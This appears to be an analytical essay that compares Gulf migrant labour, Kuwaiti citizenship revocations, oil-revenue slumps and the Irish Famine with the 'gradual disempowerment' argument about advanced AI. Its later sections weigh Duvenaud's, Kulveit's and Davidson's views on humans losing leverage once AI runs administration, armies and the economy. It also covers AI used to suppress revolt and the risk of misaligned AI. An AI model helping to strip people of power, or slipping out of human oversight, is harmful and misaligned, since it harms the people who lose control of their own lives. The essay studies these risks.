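The families of migrant workers who die in the Gulf live in Nepal, Bangladesh or Kerala, and most of the workers live apart from citizens. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many Gulf citizens knew any of the dead, but a rough calculation suggests very few. If 10,000 of some 20 million Asian migrants die each year, the yearly risk is about one in 2,000. A Kuwaiti who knew 20 workers would lose one about once a century. The deaths leave families abroad bereaved, but most citizens can learn of them only from the news.

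Citizens do hear about it when many people die at once. In June 2024 a fire in a crowded workers' building in Mangaf, Kuwait, killed about 50 people, most of them Indian. Officials quickly made arrests and ordered inspections of other buildings. Deaths from heat, which happen one at a time, attract no such response. Similarly, starvation deaths in India brought quick help, but chronic hunger did not.

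Migrants have some leverage because the Gulf states need their work. Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait went on strike over their pay in 2008. The government deported hundreds of them, but it also introduced a minimum wage for cleaners. If machines did the cleaning, nobody would have to do it in dangerous heat, but people who, like the strikers, had no vote and no right to stay would lose this leverage.

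### How much comfortable people have lost

Well-off people without power have arguably lost little. One vote among millions almost never decides an election, and most people in any country have little influence over its future. Hundreds of millions of Indians could vote and still went hungry. Many of them would have traded their vote for a Kuwaiti's salary, medical care and subsidised house.

But people who receive comfort as a favour cannot insist on keeping it. Between August 2024 and the following spring, Kuwait took citizenship away from at least 37,000 people, according to Agence France-Presse. About 26,000 of them were women, many of whom had become Kuwaiti by marriage. One woman learned she had lost her citizenship when her card was declined after an exercise class because her bank account had been frozen.

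The government said it was correcting abuses of the nationality law. It later promised that women who had married into citizenship would keep their benefits, but the women had to rely on that promise because Kuwaiti courts cannot review decisions about nationality. Before these decisions, the women were as comfortable as their neighbours and would have had no physical sign that their position was insecure.

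Most Kuwaitis have kept their benefits for more than sixty years, which counts against the idea that rulers will drop people as soon as those people stop paying taxes. But advanced AI might remove some of the reasons Gulf rulers have to be generous. They still need citizens to staff ministries and armies, and they fear revolt, as the handouts of 2011 suggest. If AI systems did the administrative work and could stop a revolt before it began, a ruler would need another motive to keep paying. He might have one, since supporting everybody would cost a small share of a vastly richer economy, but people would then depend on his goodwill and that of his successors.

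### When oil income falls

Past falls in oil income give some idea of what warning people would get. The price of oil fell from nearly 37 dollars a barrel in 1980 to under 20 after 1985. *Pathways to instability* (Vlaskamp, 2025) compared 29 oil-rich countries during this slump. All the countries that became unstable depended heavily on oil but had little of it per person. They also had either a government that relied on favours to loyal groups, fairly generous public services, or considerable political freedom.

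Kuwait had a great deal of oil per person and large savings, so it could go on supporting its citizens. But the emir dissolved the National Assembly in 1986, during the oil slump and the Iran-Iraq War. Kuwaitis campaigned for its return in 1989 and 1990, but elections resumed only in 1992, after Iraq had invaded and a foreign coalition had driven it out. Citizens had lost political power while remaining comfortable, and they noticed because their parliament had closed. If an assembly stayed open but left its decisions to AI advisers, citizens would find the loss of power much harder to notice.

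The next long slump hurt foreign workers first. Oil prices fell sharply from mid-2014, the Saudi government delayed payments to building companies, and some of those companies stopped paying their staff. By the summer of 2016 thousands of Indian workers were short of food, and India's consulate in Jeddah was handing out meals in their camps. That September the Saudi government cut allowances for its own employees, who include a large share of working Saudis. Hunger in the camps could have been an early warning to these employees, but only if they had heard about it and connected it with their own pay.

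The government restored the allowances in April 2017, amid public discontent, so Saudis seem to have had some leverage without elections. But in 2018 the government introduced a 5 per cent sales tax, and in 2020, when oil prices collapsed again, it tripled the rate and stopped a monthly cost-of-living payment. No elected parliament followed. This fits the political scientist John Waterbury's objection, which Ross quotes, that taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

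Longer declines in oil production have had more hopeful results. Andersen and colleagues followed their 36 countries after production per person peaked. Over the next ten years, government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of GDP, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores were about nine percentage points higher than the general trend among these countries would predict. Something else might have caused these changes, but they are what one would expect if rulers had less money to keep taxes low and soldiers loyal.

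An oil state that runs short of money has to encourage its citizens to work so that it can tax them, which gives them back some leverage. People in an AI-funded state might not regain leverage this way. If AI could do nearly all the work more cheaply, a government short of money would gain little by taxing people and could save a good deal by cutting their payments.

Kuwait is now under this kind of financial pressure. Al Majalla's *أزمة هرمز تكشف هشاشة الاقتصاد الكويتي* describes how disruption to oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz exposed the country's dependence on oil. The government spent 23.6 billion dinars in the 2025–26 financial year and took in 16.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026). Borrowing and savings can cover such a gap for years, and Arab Times' *Kuwait borrowed $25 billion in the last 5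 years!* (2026) reports that the borrowing could continue.

The National Assembly used to have a say in this. For years it refused to renew the law allowing the government to borrow, and its members often defended or tried to extend citizens' benefits. After the emir suspended the assembly, the government introduced a new borrowing law by decree in 2025. MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026) reports that another decree, in September 2026, let the treasury borrow within strict limits from Kuwait's savings fund for future generations.

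So far, the main signs of trouble are in Kuwait's state accounts. Arab Times' *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles* (2026) reports that the 2026–27 budget still subsidises basic goods. A family collecting its subsidised food could not tell from the shopping that the state was running down its savings, or that the assembly that might have objected was closed.

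## Ireland, 1845 to 1852: hunger that everyone saw and the hungry could not stop

Irish labourers in the late 1840s could see their potatoes rotting, whereas Kuwaiti families saw no sign of trouble when they shopped. Newspapers reported the deaths that followed, Parliament debated them, and officials had a good idea of how many people needed food. About a million people still died. The labourers felt the harm, knew it was widespread and had a fair idea of what would help, but could not make anyone provide it.

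### The loss of the potato

Potato blight reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845. According to the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, in *Ireland's Great Famine*, it destroyed about a third of that year's crop and nearly all of the next. It largely spared the crop of 1847, but people had planted so few potatoes that the harvest was small. The blight then ruined most of the 1848 crop.

The poorest third of the population, about three million people, ate almost nothing but potatoes. A man ate 4 or 5 kilograms a day. People had no cheaper food to switch to. Ó Gráda (2018), in *The Next World and the New World*, adds that farmers effectively paid most of their labourers in potatoes, so the blight destroyed wages as well as food.

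The first winter brought hardship but few extra deaths. Officials and newspapers recorded the first deaths from starvation in the autumn of 1846, and deaths peaked in the following winter and spring. Most victims died of infectious diseases such as typhus and dysentery. Some western counties lost a quarter of their people, while Down and Wexford, on the east coast, lost hardly any.

The total of one million deaths, about an eighth of the population, is an informed guess, because Ireland did not yet register deaths. The publisher's summary of Mokyr's *Why Ireland Starved* gives 1.5 million. About two million people emigrated between 1845 and 1855, according to the historian James Donnelly in an essay for the BBC.

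Donnelly also estimates that landlords evicted as many as 500,000 people between 1846 and 1854. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites estimates of 250,000 to 500,000 *families*. At five people to a family, the higher figure would be 2.5 million, more than a quarter of the population, so it probably counts people, not families. Nobody has an exact number, because the police recorded evictions only from 1849 and landlords let some families back in as caretakers.

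### What Parliament and the newspapers knew

Peter Ward, a priest in the remote western parish of Partry, wrote to a local newspaper in early 1847 to name five parishioners who had died of hunger in six days. In May 1849 he told the archbishop of Dublin that 1,900 people in the area had died and more than 700 families were wandering without food or shelter, and the archbishop sent £1. That August, newspapers in Dublin, Belfast and Waterford printed Ward's account of families lying dead together in their huts. Ó Gráda, who tells the story, finds Ward's numbers plausible because the parish's population fell from 4,505 to 3,073 between the 1841 and 1851 censuses.

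The government had its own sources of information besides priests. For part of 1847 it employed 12,000 officials in Ireland, who counted the labourers on public works, the rations and the people in workhouses. Official figures for early August 1849 show 203,199 people living on relief inside the workhouses and 666,224 outside them. British ministers therefore did not have the excuse of China's leaders in 1959, who believed their country had grain that did not exist.

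In February 1847 the Irish leader Daniel O'Connell also warned the House of Commons that a quarter of Ireland's people would die unless Britain helped them. The next month a group of Irish landlords and politicians told the prime minister, Lord John Russell, that the English could feed the Irish for many years, help them to emigrate, or "suffer them to starve by millions". Two years later Charles Wood, the minister in charge of the Treasury, told the Commons that Ireland's population had fallen partly through "disease brought on by an insufficient supply of food".

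People in Britain gave generously at first, as did Quakers and Catholics in many countries, but their sympathy faded before the famine ended. The historian Peter Gray, in *Was the Great Irish Famine a Colonial Famine?*, describes how the London press swung between compassion and hostile stereotypes, and grew more hostile over time.

Everybody knew that blight had caused the shortage, although nobody found a reliable defence against it until the 1890s. People disagreed about why so many were dying. Irish nationalists blamed the government. Charles Trevelyan, who ran relief policy at the Treasury, blamed a habit of relying on the state, especially among Irish landlords, and believed that God had sent the blight to expose it. A minister who agreed with him could see withholding relief as part of the cure for that habit.

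### Public works, soup and a quarter of an acre

In the winter of 1846–47 the government's main response was to offer paid work, much of it building roads. By spring it employed 700,000 people, one in twelve of the population. Public works later prevented mass starvation in Maharashtra, but in Ireland they paid too little to buy food at famine prices. Malnourished people had to work outdoors in harsh weather, which often cut their paid hours. The works did nothing for those too weak to work. One official told Russell it would be far better to pay the poor to stay in their hovels. Some families left their dead unburied until Sunday so that men on the works could attend the funeral without losing a day's wages.

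The government then tried giving food away. From March 1847, local committees bought food, cooked it and handed out rations, mostly a thin gruel. At the peak in July they fed about three million people a day, more than a third of the population. Deaths from starvation and disease fell sharply. Deaths usually fall in summer anyway, so the rations don't explain the whole drop, but Ó Gráda calls the scope of the achievement undeniable. Donnelly calls the scheme remarkably cheap.

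In mid-August the government began closing the kitchens, except in a few devastated areas, and by the end of September it had ended the scheme. Officials knew from their own counts how many people were eating the rations. They closed the kitchens because food prices had dropped, they expected a good harvest, and they feared that free food would make people dependent.

A law passed that June had already made Irish taxpayers pay the whole cost of relief from late summer. The poorest districts had the most people to feed and the fewest who could pay. Relief now depended on 130 workhouses. When a workhouse was full, local officials could support people outside it, but only those who held no more than a quarter of an acre of land. William Gregory, an Irish landlord and MP, had proposed this condition.

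A family with three acres therefore had to choose between eating that winter and keeping the land where it might grow food the next year. Many who lost their homes built shelters of branches and turf, called scalpeens, on waste ground. *Famine Clearances* reports that enormous numbers of them died there, and that many stayed away from workhouses until they were in the last stages of hunger or disease. They had reason to fear the workhouses, where about a quarter of the famine's deaths took place. Almost as many inmates died of famine-related causes in 1849–50 as in 1847–48.

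### Few votes, and landlords who preferred cattle

Ireland had been part of the United Kingdom since 1801 and elected 105 of about 650 members of the House of Commons. Catholics had been able to sit there since 1829. But property qualifications kept the vote from the great majority of Irish men, including nearly everyone who lived on potatoes. Irish MPs could describe the famine to Parliament, as O'Connell did, but they were too few to outvote the other members.

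The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed the starving. The United Kingdom held a general election in August 1847, in the middle of a famine, and Russell concluded that his government had lost seats by helping too much. "We have in the opinion of Great Britain done too much for Ireland," he wrote. Hunger mattered to voters, but most of them were not hungry and expected to pay for relief.

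When a later plan for jobs and assisted emigration failed, Russell again blamed the British people, more than the Treasury, for refusing to spend more. He had an obvious motive for making that excuse, but his government had no majority in Parliament, and Gray thinks this weakness made it unusually sensitive to newspapers and public opinion in Britain.

Tenants normally have some leverage over a landlord because he needs their rent. Those who could no longer pay after the blight lost that leverage. Landlords' income from rent fell by as much as a third, and they owed the poor tax on any holding worth less than £4 a year, so a small tenant could now cost them more than he brought in. IrelandXO, an Irish heritage site, explains that many landlords cleared whole clusters of tenants to make way for grazing, which paid better. Scoilnet's *The Great Irish Famine*, a history for schools, notes that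 the number of farms larger than fifty acres had increased greatly by 1851.

Old debts ruined some landlords, and from 1849 a new court sold off bankrupt estates. But Ó Gráda finds that for landlords as a class, later gains more than made up for the losses from a smaller population. The relative prices of products that needed a lot of land and little labour rose, and the remaining tenants paid their rent more promptly.

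People protested and rioted over food at first, then stopped as "hope and anger gave way to despair". This fits the observation by Ancel Keys and his colleagues that severe starvation makes people easier to control, although the British army was also there to put down unrest. Many people with some money left the country. In 1849 a priest in Kenmare, in the south-west, wrote that the better-off farmers and labourers were fleeing to America while the most miserable stayed behind. Emigration saved many lives, but it also took away people who might have had the strength and money to organise.

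Taxpayers had more leverage than the starving, and some used it to obstruct relief. In Bantry, County Cork, farmers kept a finished workhouse shut for nineteen months by refusing to pay the tax that would have funded it.

### Whether Britain could have saved more people

Historians disagree about how many deaths the government could have prevented. Donnelly accepts that the shortage of 1846–47 was real, and too large to cover even if Ireland had kept all the grain it exported. But merchants then imported so much maize that from about the beginning of 1848 there was enough food for everyone. He thinks the government should have banned grain exports in the first terrible winter, paid higher wages on the public works, kept the soup kitchens open, relaxed the rules on relief and restrained evictions. Above all, it should have kept paying for relief after the summer of 1847.

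The economic historian Joel Mokyr tested common explanations of Irish poverty against statistics and reached an even firmer conclusion. Times Higher Education's *Victorians and King Edwards on trial* summarises his view that Britain "could certainly have saved Ireland from famine had it possessed the will".

Ó Gráda is more doubtful about ordinary relief. He agrees that stinginess caused deaths, but argues that public works, soup and workhouses could not replace the potato, on which a system of farming and wages had depended. People who survived on soup until 1848 still had no way to earn a living, so he thinks the government should have funded emigration. Half of the £4.5 million it spent on public works could have paid for 200,000 people to go overseas, at about £11 each.

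He points to some of the poorest emigrants as evidence that this could have worked. Lord Lansdowne, a landlord in Kerry, paid for destitute tenants to go to New York. Most arrived penniless and illiterate and lived in slums, yet among those who opened accounts at one savings bank there, the median first deposit was 99 dollars, compared with 60 dollars for Irish customers generally. Those without accounts may have done much worse, but on one street where many of Lansdowne's former tenants lived, three-fifths of their families had an account.

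Britain also had a financial crisis in 1847. The historian Charles Read describes the famine as a disaster of economic policy that happened despite good intentions, and argues that the money markets left the government little room to borrow for relief. Ó Gráda replies that a government which *felt* unable to borrow was still making a choice. The Treasury had already spent about £8 million, nearly 2 per cent of GDP, though it meant to recover most of that from Irish taxpayers.

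Edward Twisleton, one of the most senior officials in charge of Irish relief, believed that Britain still had money. In 1849 he told a parliamentary committee that letting fellow subjects starve was a deep disgrace, and contrasted it with Britain's spending on conquests in India. Gray rejects the claim that the government intended genocide, but concludes that it let hundreds of thousands of people die when a more active policy might have saved them.

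The soup kitchens are the best evidence that the state could have done more. It fed three million people cheaply within a few months, in a year of financial crisis. Ó Gráda is probably right that more soup would not have given them a livelihood, but people who survived another winter could have emigrated or found work later.

Sen's explanation, that Ireland's rulers did not have to answer to the Irish, fits most of this. But self-government might not have been enough. Gray points out that Finland, which largely ran its own affairs, had a devastating famine in 1867–68.

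### Why states have looked after people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst states and economies of the past relied on people, so they would eventually collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. The researchers worry that AI will remove this limit.

The Irish famine suggests that the limit was weaker than they imply. The British state neglected a large part of its own population for years and did not collapse. It needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but not those particular people. A group may be useful to a government even if most of the group's members are easy to replace. In 1830 Irishmen made up about two-fifths of the ordinary soldiers in the British army, yet the army could still find recruits if labourers in Mayo died.

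David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thinks Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them, and because giving them freedom and property was the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said.

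If machines do the work, unemployed citizens pay the government little tax and may spend their free time campaigning for a larger basic income, since that is their only way to get richer. Duvenaud expects this to make politics unstable and to give governments a reason to reduce people's influence. Automating the army would remove another check on power, because anyone who seizes power today has to persuade large numbers of soldiers to obey. Even rentier states still need some citizens as soldiers and officials.

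Duvenaud thinks people could be comfortable for a long time after this, because goods and services would become very cheap. They might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. The frightening phase comes later, when that economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. A family living on one acre would then be occupying space that could support millions of digital minds, and a government might come to see this as "criminally decadent". It might tax the family off its land, much as property taxes now push some old people out of large houses.

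In this story people do notice when they can no longer afford food or a home. But they lost their jobs, their place in the army and much of their political influence while they were still comfortable, so by the time they go hungry they no longer have the means to respond. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, similarly argues that disempowerment would become visible only once it was irreversible. In the paper's simulation, common safeguards delay that point by ten or fifteen years. The simulation assumes that each crisis reduces governments' ability to plan ahead, so it illustrates the fear but provides little evidence for it.

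Keeping people alive might cost a vast economy almost nothing, and Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive explanation for why humans would fail to keep even a small share of it.

### Tom Davidson's reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who researches the risk of AI-enabled coups, argued that people could study gradual harms and respond as they emerged. He also doubted that the end of human wages would leave humanity poor. He argued that humans own the machines, buildings and companies, so all income would go to humans if AI systems earned no wages. If AI systems did earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone with enough computing power can make more copies. If they earned more than that, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to humans.

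People would also have better advice than any previous generation. An owner or a president with a truthful, highly capable assistant would hear that his policy was leading to his own ruin. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so Davidson expects their leaders to be able to reach an agreement, especially if they deal with one another repeatedly and AI helps them negotiate. Companies could also set millions of AI systems to work on alignment during the years a gradual decline would take, so moderately misaligned AI might not stay misaligned.

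For these reasons he does not think handing decisions to AI is a loss in itself. If the AI is well aligned, refusing to hand over control could be a mistake, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

Davidson takes more seriously the part of the argument about power ending up with a few owners, executives and officials, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. He guesses that all humans losing power after alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either such extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even when he tried to make the best case for the other side, he found it hard to believe that everyone could be about to die without people seeing it coming and trying hard to coordinate.

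Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that shares and tax revenue protect people only while a state enforces property rights and collects the taxes. People can also keep formal ownership but lose control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how they are spent. Another commenter objected that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they had learned from such examples. This supports Davidson, since it suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing power and resist.

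Davidson also asked why property would depend on the state more than it does now. Duvenaud's interview contains a good answer. Someone who loses his savings today can usually work and start again, but if nobody will pay for his labour, he may never recover. Davidson has suggested a partial remedy in which a government gives everyone money from taxes on AI, requires them to invest it and lets them spend only the returns. People would then not need a new handout every year, but they would still depend on the government not to confiscate the investments.

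Duvenaud agrees that truthful advice is the biggest reason for hope. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as governments did before the First World War. He also doubts that governments would let ordinary people use AI that was very good at organising protests against them. Officials might have assistants that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had a restricted version.

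### What Ireland can and cannot tell us about AI

The famine fits Davidson's expectation of concentrated power better than it fits total disempowerment. Some humans, including ministers, British voters and many landlords, kept their power throughout, but that did not help a tenant in Partry.

The Irish famine also weakens the case for waiting until harms emerge. The government had years of detailed warnings, and its most effective relief came in 1847, well before the famine ended. Support for relief then declined, partly because people were tired of hearing about the famine.

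Ministers also had truthful advisers. Twisleton told them that people were starving, and so did Lord Clarendon, who headed the Irish government and repeatedly asked for more money. Davidson has a slightly different situation in mind, in which AI warns powerful people about a threat to themselves, whereas Twisleton and Clarendon were warning ministers about a threat to other people. Powerful people are more likely to act on a warning about themselves, but that would protect the rest of us only if we were in the same danger.

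Much as Davidson would predict, people with capital mostly survived, while those who had only their labour and a potato patch often died. The quarter-acre rule made this worse by requiring hungry families to give up their land in exchange for food. A future government could repeat the mistake by making people sell their shares before they qualify for a basic income.

The comparison is weakest on how people lose leverage. Machines had taken some work from poor Irish families before the famine, as factories undercut spinning and weaving at home, but those families had never had much political power. Citizens of rich democracies can all vote. They would also enter a gradual decline with courts, unions and savings, and they are used to being listened to. Ireland shows what happens to hungry people without leverage, but not whether people who have leverage would allow themselves to lose it.

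Prejudice also made the famine worse. Many British voters saw the Irish poor as lazy and foreign, and most voters in a country run by AI would presumably not see themselves that way. An economy transformed by AI would also have far more to spare, but Britain was already the richest country in the world, and feeding three million people had cost it little.

Other differences make the AI case look worse. Two million people escaped Ireland to places where employers wanted them, but if AI replaced human labour everywhere, emigrants would have nowhere better to go. The famine also left Ireland with fewer labourers, so the survivors could bargain for higher wages. If machines did the work, the survivors of a famine would not gain that bargaining power.
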